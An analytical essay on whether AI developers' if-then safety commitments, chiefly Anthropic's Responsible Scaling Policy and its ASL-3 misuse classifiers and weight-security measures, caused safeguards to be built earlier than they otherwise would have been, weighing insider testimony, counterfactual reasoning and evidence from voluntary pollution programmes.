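# Did If-Then Safety Commitments Make AI Developers Build Safeguards Earlier?

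## What the commitments say and what it would mean for them to work

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that the company will delay development or release if they are not. Leading developers began making such promises in 2023. The documents that contain them are generally called safety frameworks, and they include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained if-then commitments in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He wrote that they appeal partly because people who expect dangerous AI very soon and people who doubt it will ever come can accept the same promise, since the doubters expect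 it to require little beyond some testing.

Supporters also hoped that the promises would change what companies worked on. A developer that cannot release its next model without a working safeguard has a reason to start on the safeguard now. When Anthropic announced its policy, it described solving safety problems as the way to "unlock further scaling". The promise would be a forcing function, a rule or public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Even if a company kept every promise, that would not show that the promises had this effect, because the company might have built the safeguards just as early without them.

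### One commitment in detail

Anthropic's promise about weapons of mass destruction is the best case to study, because it is specific and the company has acted on it. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

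The "then" is a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Under ASL-2, the baseline, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs some automated detection and defends itself against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand determined misuse and capable non-state attackers. ASL-4 was to add protection from states, but Anthropic never fully defined it.

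Each level has two parts. Deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a released model. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic must show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. It must also show that it can find and repair breaches quickly. The main worry is the universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous domain and so could provide help throughout a weapons project. Anthropic does not count it as a failure if someone extracts one commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Its main tool against universal jailbreaks is the misuse classifier, a separate model or probe that checks prompts and answers and blocks dangerous content.

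The other half is weight security, which means preventing anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any classifier and train it to stop refusing requests. The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic expected the standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its staff. That is a large share for a growing company, so it matters how much the company would have spent on security anyway.

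The commitment also needs a consequence if the safeguards are not ready. In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with its safety procedures. Under this pause commitment, development or deployment stops until the required safeguards exist. By 2025 the company had added several steps before a pause. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers outright or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also stop training models of equal or greater capability until the security half of ASL-3 was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

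Under one clause, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. ASL-3 came into force this way in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the new protections without having determined whether the model needed them.

### A common scale for weight security

ASL-3 is one company's label, so people in the field mostly compare companies using the five security levels that the American research organisation RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop.

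- SL1 stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who fire off untargeted attacks. Standard commercial products and sensible login rules go most of the way.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy opportunity. It amounts to good industry practice applied everywhere, with no allowance for a hostile employee.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders. The company has to cut the number of people and programs that can touch the weights.
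- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, of a kind that the top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year. Software alone no longer suffices, and critical protections move into hardware.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first version of a standard for it in May 2026.

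Anthropic's ASL-3 sits close to SL3, although RAND's level takes in insiders whom Anthropic's leaves out. The security half of ASL-4 corresponded to SL4.

### Who promised, and when

Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It drew on a scheme that the testing group ARC Evals, now METR, was developing. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

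By December 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): the three pioneers plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, gives the same number. Not all twelve frameworks are if-then commitments. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. In some jurisdictions, the promises were also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

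### Three things "it worked" can mean

People who say the commitments worked might mean that a company had safeguards *earlier* than it would have without the promise. They might also mean that the safeguards came *in time*, before the models acquired the dangerous capability, or that they were *stronger* than they would otherwise have been. People often switch between these claims, and the switch is easy to miss because all three are favorable.

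A hypothetical timeline shows how they differ. Three developers each make a promise in month 0, and each developer's models acquire the dangerous capability in month 24. The safeguard is a misuse classifier, and its strength is the share of serious attacks it blocks.

| Developer | With the promise | Without the promise | Earlier? | In time? | Stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 20, blocks 90% | Month 20, blocks 90% | No | Yes | No |
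| B | Month 28, blocks 90% | Month 36, blocks 90% | Yes | No | No |
| C | Month 23, blocks 90% | Month 18, blocks 60% | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the three developers, only B built its first classifier earlier because of its promise, although its models were still dangerous for four months without one. A's record looks better because its classifier was running four months before it was needed, but its business customers had been asking for one, and A would have built the same classifier on the same day without a promise. C had planned a crude filter for month 18. Its promise set a higher standard, so C built a better classifier instead, which was ready five months later than the filter would have been.

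C's case also shows that "earlier" is ambiguous until we specify how good a safeguard must be to count. C's first classifier came late, but without the promise C might not have had one that reached 90% until month 40, or ever.

A developer can also have safeguards in place on time by holding back a release until the classifier is ready, even if the classifier is finished no sooner than it otherwise would have been. Such a delay may well be more valuable to the public than faster development of safeguards, but evidence of a delay does not show that the company built anything sooner.

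### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the commitment. For a given safeguard at a given standard, let T₁ be the date the company reached that standard and T₀ the date it would have reached it without the commitment. The commitment brought the safeguard forward by T₀ − T₁. If the difference is zero, the commitment did not speed up the safeguard, even if the company met its deadline. The commitment's effect on strength is the difference, on a given date, between how good the safeguard was and how good it would have been without the commitment.

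The imagined company must differ from the real one only in not having made the promise. It has the same staff, with the same fears about bioweapons and the theft of its most valuable asset, and it keeps doing whatever it was already doing. This makes it hard to credit Anthropic's policy with everything that came after it. On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic already ran a classifier over users' prompts and the model's answers, and it described the ASL-3 measures as in preparation. Many of its ASL-2 measures overlapped with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House two months before. But some of that preparation may have begun because the policy was coming, so the publication date doesn't cleanly separate what the policy caused from what would have happened anyway.

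Only T₁ is on record. T₀ has to be inferred, which is very hard in this case. A dozen companies are too few for statistics, and only three of them had frameworks before the Seoul summit. The companies also chose their own commitments. One whose leaders worry about bioweapons is more likely both to write a bioweapons threshold and to build bioweapons classifiers, even if neither causes the other. Outsiders also can't see the budgets, so they don't know how many engineers worked on classifiers in 2024 or which projects managers postponed to free them. Anthropic's figure of 5 to 10% of staff was a forecast of what the standard would require, and it didn't account for staff who would have done security work anyway.

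Whether and when a model crosses a threshold is uncertain, which mostly weakens the claim that safeguards came in time. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic foresaw that there might be "a substantial period" when it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Claude Opus 4 arrived in such a period. The date ASL-3 came into force is therefore when Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. The date the danger became real, if it did, is not on record. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, gives a more recent example, which concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 9, 2026, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the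 threshold, judging by what it expected of future models. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, but together they make the crossing hard to date.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company that judges whether a threshold has been crossed must also carry out the measures that follow. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. If a company declared a crossing late, its safeguards would appear timely even if they came after the model had crossed the threshold.

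### What evidence is left

Dated policies, model reports and public goals are the firmest evidence, because they show what a company had promised and what it had built by a certain day. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give an unusually clear example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of developing, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It reported completion on October 6, 2026. This establishes T₁ to the day but not T₀, since a company can set a target for work it means to do anyway.

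Only insiders know directly what a deadline changed, such as who moved teams, what work was delayed, and what persuaded people in meetings. Anthropic, for instance, said it worked on ASL-3 protections early to be ready before they might be required and to get a head start on improving them. But insiders have a stake in the answer, so their testimony deserves more weight when it is specific or embarrassing to them.

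Comparisons can give a rough idea of what would have happened without a commitment. We can compare companies that have thresholds with companies that don't, or compare the risks a single company's commitment covers with those it leaves out. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold and required safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, but for cyberattacks it promised only to keep assessing the risk. If safeguards had developed equally fast in both areas, the commitment would appear to have had no effect. If they had developed faster for weapons, the commitment could explain the difference, but so could the fact that a pandemic would be worse than a cyberattack.

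Changes over time allow a similar comparison within one company. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026 but kept its ASL-3 protections. If the prospect of a pause had been driving safeguard work, work on the next level of safeguards should have slowed afterwards, unless another reason for the work replaced it. New laws and much stronger models arrived in the same months, and either could have provided that reason.

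## The view that commitments pulled safeguards forward

The original argument appears in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an essay that the testing group METR posted a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. METR argued that a developer that adopts such a policy can no longer rely on general statements about caution. It has to decide which dangerous capabilities its current protections couldn't handle, what would have to improve before they could, and therefore which tests and protections to work on next. The developer also commits to making its protections adequate if it wants to keep building more capable models, so a large security budget doesn't meet the commitment if the security is still inadequate.

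Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment applied this idea to planning. Suppose a company forecasts that in N years its models will be able to coach a novice through building a weapon. It can work backwards from that date to decide how many people it needs working on jailbreaks and security today. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and METR had likewise warned that such promises would not be enough to contain the risk. The narrower hope was that a promise would push companies to make these preparations.

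### From a launch rule to a staffed project

In most companies, a safety team competes for engineers with teams whose work brings in money, and it tends to lose when a product is otherwise ready to ship. A launch rule changes this because the product can't ship without the safety team's work. Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, described the effect to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He said safety teams were under the same pressure as product teams. About once a week, someone from one of them asked him when ASL-3 models would arrive, because their work was due when models reached a certain capability and nobody could tell them when that would happen.

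Joseph also said that all the planning for training Claude 3, the company's new model that year, had depended on the tests for dangerous capabilities, and that many of the researchers who normally make models more capable had worked hard on those tests. This is a concrete change in how researchers spent their time, but a company can test diligently without building its safeguards any earlier.

The main early testimony on staffing is *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, which Anthropic's chief executive delivered to governments and other developers in November 2023. He advised companies to write their safety protocols into product and research requirements, and to tell staff that a missed deadline would hold up training and shipping. He said that Anthropic's security, red-teaming, interpretability, and trust and safety teams had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring"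 to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. The policy was then about six weeks old, so either the hiring had only just begun or some of it came before the policy. Amodei had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the document for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs, so managers may well have started recruiting while the two were still drafting it.

Building a safeguard that spans departments takes coordination as well as hiring. A misuse classifier needs researchers to train it, engineers to run it efficiently on every prompt, and sales staff to explain to a customer why it blocked a harmless question about chemistry. Any of these groups can stall the project by putting other work first. A published goal backed by the leadership sets the same priority for all of them. *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a blogger's annotated excerpts from a recorded discussion among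 the company's founders, contains several statements to this effect. Amodei said that the policy blocks the plans of any part of the organisation that is out of line with the company's safety values. Chris Olah, another co-founder, said that the policy aligned every team's incentives with safety, since a lack of progress would block the company.

The blogger doubted that the policy mattered as much to most staff as the founders suggested. One reader proposed a survey asking employees what the policy required and whether it had affected their work. The results would be better evidence than the founders' impressions, since an executive who wrote the rules would have trouble noticing who ignores them.

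Supporters also expected the effect to spread to other developers. Karnofsky argued in his primer that if developers can sell a powerful model only with strong protections, they will begin to compete on those protections. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. It depends on rivals adopting similar rules and copying the safeguards that work.

### What an early start is worth

An if-then commitment can also justify waiting. Joseph saw this as an advantage, because if dangerous models turned out to be ten years away instead of two, Anthropic would not have put costly measures in place before it needed them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the company should already be practising because progress was so fast. Joseph answered that companies routinely plan ahead for commercial deadlines. He added that Anthropic had set its warning tests well short of the truly dangerous capabilities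 to leave time to react, though he conceded that a margin of only a week's training would be "really scary".

A hypothetical example shows when a company would start building a safeguard early. The safeguard takes 12 months to build. The company's models are equally likely to cross the capability threshold at month 6, 12 or 18, and the company may not launch a model past the threshold until the safeguard works. It can start building now or in six months.

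| Threshold arrives | Launch delay if work starts now | Launch delay if work starts at month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Month 12 | None | 6 months |
| Month 18 | None | None |
| Average | 2 months | 6 months |

Starting now avoids four months of expected delay. If each month of delay costs $50 million, starting early is worth $200 million, so the company has a financial reason to do it even if no one there cares about weapons. Part of this incentive comes from uncertainty about the date. If managers knew the threshold would arrive at month 18, they could wait until month 6 to start and lose nothing.

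That figure applies only if the company will hold the launch. If there is only a 10% chance that it would, the early start saves $20 million in expectation. Suppose that moving engineers onto the safeguard six months early costs $40 million in other work. A company certain to obey its rule would start at once, while one with a 10% chance of obeying it would wait. The break-even point is a 20% chance. Two companies could therefore publish identical promises and respond in opposite ways, depending on how likely their managers think they are to obey them.

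Outsiders doubted that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause. After the company dropped the commitment, Williams and Freund wrote that they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. A reviewer of *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did not expect one either. But whether the promise brought work forward depends on what people inside the company believed when they assigned engineers, and Joseph and Olah both spoke as if it really would block the company. If their colleagues agreed with them in 2024, the promise could have brought work forward that year even if the company would never have kept it under pressure.

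### Why the promise need not be ironclad

Karnofsky's explanation relies much less on the threat of a delayed launch. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, and that July he looked back on the policies in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said companies were meant to state publicly what they thought safe development required and then try very hard to get there. "We will at least be embarrassed if we can't," he said. He added that neither he nor METR had made a unilateral pause the central idea.

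METR's 2023 essay supports his claim. It proposed an escape clause for a developer that believed its rivals' continued scaling was unacceptably risky and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. Such a developer could carry on, but would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. METR argued that developers would still prioritize protections to avoid making that announcement. At the summit, Amodei described Anthropic's policy in firmer terms and mentioned no such exception.

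Karnofsky also argued that commitments give a company's staff a shared goal. He described a fast-moving company with "a zillion priorities", in which it was hard to imagine people working through every item on a long safety checklist unless a policy required it. He gave Anthropic's classifiers and an increase in its security staff as examples. On this view, even a loosely worded commitment influences what a company does, because colleagues keep asking whether the company is meeting it. Karnofsky had come to prefer vaguer commitments for that reason and because they leave companies free to change their methods.

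The invented example can also include embarrassment. The safeguard is late in one case out of three if work starts now, and in two if work starts at month 6. If launching without it would cost the company the equivalent of $300 million in lost trust, departing staff and attention from regulators, and there is a 90% chance that the company would launch anyway, starting early avoids $90 million of expected embarrassment (90% of a third of $300 million). Adding the $20 million from avoided delay brings the benefit to $110 million, well above the $40 million cost, so even a company that will almost certainly break its promise may have good reason to start early.

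Without the launch rule, the early start would still be worth $100 million if the embarrassment of launching a model with late protections still cost the company $300 million. But Williams and Freund argue that the pause commitment itself raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate protections, so the embarrassment might shrink once the company stops promising to wait. If its cost fell to $60 million, the early start would be worth only $20 million and the company would wait. Outsiders can't measure these sums, which is why the explanations are hard to tell apart while a pause commitment is in force and why its removal is informative.

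Anthropic is in effect relying on Karnofsky's explanation being right. Since February 2026 its policy has relied on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the Roadmap as a forcing function for work that requires cooperation, and sometimes sacrifice, from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Joseph had praised the old policy because it made safety work itself a commercial priority. That incentive is weaker when no launch depends on meeting a goal, so the company has to rely on its staff and the public to care whether it does. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees and its board, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

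### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this kind of pressure works best when a commitment is "tough and ambitious but doable". He was less hopeful about commitments so hard to meet that they amount to a promise to pause. The current policy similarly calls for goals that are "ambitious but achievable".

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that the safeguard takes 60 months to build instead of 12. Whether the company starts now or at month 6, it will not have the safeguard when any of the three thresholds arrives, so starting earlier spares it no embarrassment. Even with an immediate start, holding the launch would delay it by an average of four years and cost $2.4 billion, and few managers would believe in a rule that expensive. If the safeguard takes only three months, the company can wait until month 3 to start and never be late. The incentive to start now is strongest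 for goals that the company can reach in time only if it hurries. Real companies earn some credit for partial progress, so a distant goal may still prompt a little early work.

This is a change from the thinking of 2023. METR started from the danger and asked what protections would contain it, even when those were far beyond what developers could then build. For AI that could cause human extinction, it suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely. Amodei accepted that even ASL-3 would need research breakthroughs. Goals set this way show the public what safety would require, but they may give engineers nothing useful to do right away. A goal chosen because the company can reach it may leave a serious risk in place, and it is more likely to be something the company would have done anyway.

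### What insiders' testimony supports

Joseph, Olah, Amodei and Karnofsky are not neutral witnesses to Anthropic's policy. The first three co-founded the company, and Karnofsky (2024) disclosed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that he was married to its president and had financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same article, he compared if-then commitments to a rough first release of software, which a company ships early and keeps revising. He wrote this more than a year before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so he did not invent his support for frequent revision to excuse the change. His praise is also more credible because he has volunteered failures. He told 80,000 Hours that companies had made unreasonable commitments, some of them concerning the theft of model weights.

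The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks at least show how much pressure their designers meant to create. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, the first version of OpenAI's framework let the company release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding protections, and the company planned its safety work ahead as part of the same process. Google DeepMind's first framework also allowed for pausing a release, but it left the company to decide case by case which protections each dangerous capability called for. A team there could therefore know that a pause was possible without knowing what it had to build to prevent one. By the supporters' reasoning, that should have produced less early work. The frameworks don't show whether managers at either company moved anyone to a different project.

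When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, it gave its own assessment of the policy and listed four ways it had hoped the policy would work. First, the company would have to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and so would make faster progress on them. Second, other developers would adopt similar policies. Third, each threshold crossing would provide evidence to help persuade governments and rivals to act. Fourth, governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could build alone.

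Anthropic judged that the first two had largely worked but the third mostly had not, because uncertain threshold crossings, like Claude Opus 4's, were weak evidence. Governments had also moved slowly, and without their help the protections meant for later thresholds looked nearly impossible. Part of the old policy had never been achievable for one company, and Anthropic had counted on events to make it achievable.

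On the first point, the company wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons as the example. It had also hoped for faster progress, but the success it reported was stronger safeguards. Developer C in the earlier timeline could also say that its promise led to stronger safeguards, even though the promise delayed its first classifier.

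## The view that the safeguards would have come anyway

On this view, safety frameworks recorded investments that were already under way, and companies had enough other reasons to make them. Those reasons included customers, lawsuits, governments, and employees who worried about bioweapons before anyone wrote a capability threshold. Anthropic credits its policy with stronger safeguards, but a company that carries out a published plan may have intended to do so before publishing it.

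People hint at this view more often than they argue for it. When seven companies made voluntary pledges to the White House in July 2023, the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* (2023) that the companies might already be following most of them. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) that campaigning for responsible scaling policies had brought diminishing returns since those pledges. Neither fully argued that if-then commitments changed nothing, but material for that argument is easy to find.

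### Filters and pledges before September 2023

Developers were filtering text well before the first framework. In August 2022, OpenAI gave outside programmers a moderation tool that flagged hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. In July 2023, Anthropic described more than 150 hours of testing in which biosecurity experts had tried to get dangerous information from its models, and said it had put classifier-based filters on its public model. Two months before its policy took effect, the company had identified the danger and chosen the type of tool it would later use for ASL-3.

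Those early filters don't show when the later ones would have arrived. A filter that withstands determined attackers, as ASL-3 requires, is much stronger than one that makes misuse harder. Anyone who thinks the stronger filter would have come just as soon has to assume that Anthropic would have kept improving the weaker one at the same pace without a published standard to meet.

The pledges of July 2023 were broader. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight, three of which overlap with ASL-3. Companies promised to test new models for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They also promised to protect unreleased weights by limiting access to employees whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a secure environment. The document calls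 the weights core intellectual property, so companies already had a commercial reason to protect them. The government had also begun pressing companies on security in private. A White House adviser cited in GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) said officials had already briefed leading developers on cybersecurity.

The pledges were voluntary too, but they were not if-then commitments. Companies didn't specify which attackers their security had to stop, which capability would require stronger security, or what they would do if they fell short. A company could therefore keep its pledge with security well below ASL-3.

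The record since then is hard to interpret. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 on what they had disclosed by the end of that year. Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce that figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft shared the top score of two questions out of three.

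A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security, and some of the signatories barely develop models. Still, the scores give little reason to think the pledge alone would have led companies to ASL-3. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include progress reports, partly so that outsiders can tell whether companies did anything they would not otherwise have done.

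### Lawsuits, laws and official pressure

A company whose chatbot helped someone carry out an attack would face lawsuits and bad publicity whether or not it had a safety framework. Families have already sued over suicides. A Florida mother sued the companion service Character.AI in October 2024 after her son's death, and the parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his. Such cases give companies a strong reason to deal with everyday harms, but less reason to prepare for an attack that may never happen and in which the chatbot's part might be hard to prove.

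Legal duties to have a framework came later still. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May 2025, before any of these. But the EU's AI Act had become law in August 2024, so Anthropic may have done some of the early work because it could see European rules coming.

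Even now, the laws let companies decide most of what they are required to do. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Brittney Gallagher points out that the RAISE Act and SB 53 both have developers follow frameworks that they write themselves, and that the European code places similar obligations on companies that sign it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that, by Gallagher's account, defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. If that document satisfies the law, then the law doesn't require Anthropic to run strong classifiers.

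Since June 2026 the US government has also pressed developers directly over their releases. This pressure came too late to explain any safeguards built in 2025, but it makes it harder to interpret what companies have done since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

The laws may themselves result from the commitments. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking important promises, but he credits its policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. He also credits the policy with an idea that later appeared in both state laws. If they are right, the frameworks may deserve part of the credit for safeguards attributed to SB 53.

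How much credit the commitments deserve depends on which ones we imagine removing. If only Anthropic's had been missing in 2025, the laws would probably have come on the same day, because legislators could have copied other developers' frameworks. If there had been no frameworks at all since 2023, legislators might have passed nothing, or something stricter. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay defending the rewritten policy, argued that safety advocates had put most of their talent and money into tests and conditional commitments when they could have campaigned for direct limits on training. Another participant replied that there had been almost no political support for such limits.

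### Who makes strict promises

Employees' worries are harder to rule out as a cause than laws, because those worries existed from the start and may explain both the strict commitments and the protections. Wang and colleagues' scores fit this pattern. The seven companies that signed the White House pledges in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better.

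Karnofsky concedes part of this view. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that most of a framework's impact depends on the company having some people who take it seriously. He thinks a commitment made only to look good probably does little or nothing. A sceptic can reply that people who take bioweapons seriously would have worked on the problem without a policy. But such people can lose arguments over staff and money, and a policy may help them win.

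An invented example shows why outsiders struggle to tell these accounts apart. Its dates are when each kind of company finishes a strong misuse classifier.

| Company's staff | With a commitment | Without a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about bioweapons | Month 20 | Month 30 |
| Not worried | Month 40 | Month 40 |

Suppose that every worried company adopts a commitment and no other company does. Outsiders see the worried companies finish their classifiers at month 20 and the others at month 40. If the worried companies would have finished at month 30 without the commitment, it saved 10 months, and the staff's concern accounts for the other 10. If they would have finished at month 20 anyway, the commitment saved nothing. Outsiders see the same two dates in both cases, and may wrongly credit the commitment with the whole 20 months. They could tell the cases apart only by observing a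 company with the same worries and no commitment.

### What happened with voluntary pollution programmes

Economists have faced the same problem with voluntary programmes to cut pollution, where they could compare thousands of plants using emissions figures that the law required companies to report. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 Program. Releases fell by 47% over the programme's life, and the agency announced that it had reached the final target a year early. However, the agency measured progress from 1988, so cuts made before the programme existed counted towards its success.

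Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined the programme. Only some of the facilities had made their own commitment to it. Emissions fell over the period, but the decline was not associated with a facility's participation, and Vidovic and Khanna concluded that the reductions seemed to have happened for unrelated reasons. Because every facility's parent company had joined, differences between companies that joined and companies that did not could not distort the result. The same design would miss any effect that a parent company's promise had on all its plants at once. Other studies of the programme have had different results, including one, cited by Vidovic and Khanna, that linked facility participation to a significant fall in emissions.

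In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members and non-members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. One possible reason is that membership shielded companies from outside pressure, as King and Lenox had argued it could in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had found that companies were more likely to join if their plants polluted more than was typical for their line of business.

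King and Lenox also noticed that non-members began improving faster after Responsible Care started, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. Comparing members with non-members understates what a programme achieved if it led non-members to improve too. A comparison of AI developers could have the same problem if one developer's framework leads its rivals to build safeguards without making commitments of their own.

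These results count most against vague frameworks. The 33/50 Program set no target for individual companies and no penalty for leaving. Responsible Care specified which management practices companies should adopt but not how far they should cut pollution, and it required no outside check. Anthropic's policy is only partly an exception. It was more specific and, until 2026, carried the threat of a pause, but the company still judged its own compliance.

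### The safeguard that general motives explain least

Supporters of the commitments have a good reply to at least some of these rival causes. Customers and journalists want a chatbot that refuses obviously dangerous requests, and an ordinary filter is enough for that. Hardly any customer asks for a defence that can survive weeks of expert attempts to find a universal jailbreak on weapons questions. Such a defence costs money to run on every conversation and sometimes blocks legitimate biology, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. In his essay, Karnofsky calls building one a "somewhat odd" goal for a business, and he has the strong impression that it got the priority it did because of the policy.

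This is a good argument against lawsuits and publicity as explanations, since neither is specific to that one problem. It is weaker against the selection argument. Employees who fear an engineered pandemic have a very specific worry, and they might be expected to build a costly, narrow defence against questions about weapons.

But they could also have built something else. Karnofsky shares their concerns but wonders whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many. He concedes that it is not obvious the classifier researchers made the best use of their time. If people who cared about the risk disagreed about the project, their concern alone may not have been enough to get it finished. Without a policy, they might have settled for a broader, weaker filter, perhaps an improved version of the one Anthropic already had in July 2023. The policy could have changed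 how strong the filter had to become, and how soon.

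## The view that commitments give way before safeguards are ready

A company whose safeguard is late can avoid both delaying a launch and breaking its promise by rewriting the promise or deciding that it never covered the case at hand. Critics expect companies to do this whenever waiting becomes expensive. If the staff expect it too, the deadline gives them much less reason to build the safeguard earlier.

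Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised the problem within weeks of Anthropic publishing its policy. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he distinguished between a document that predicts what a company will do and one that binds it. He thought people were treating these policies as binding, which gave companies a reason to leave out the hardest decisions. He also thought Anthropic's policy had no real force, and both men called parts of it an IOU because the company had put off its most important decisions.

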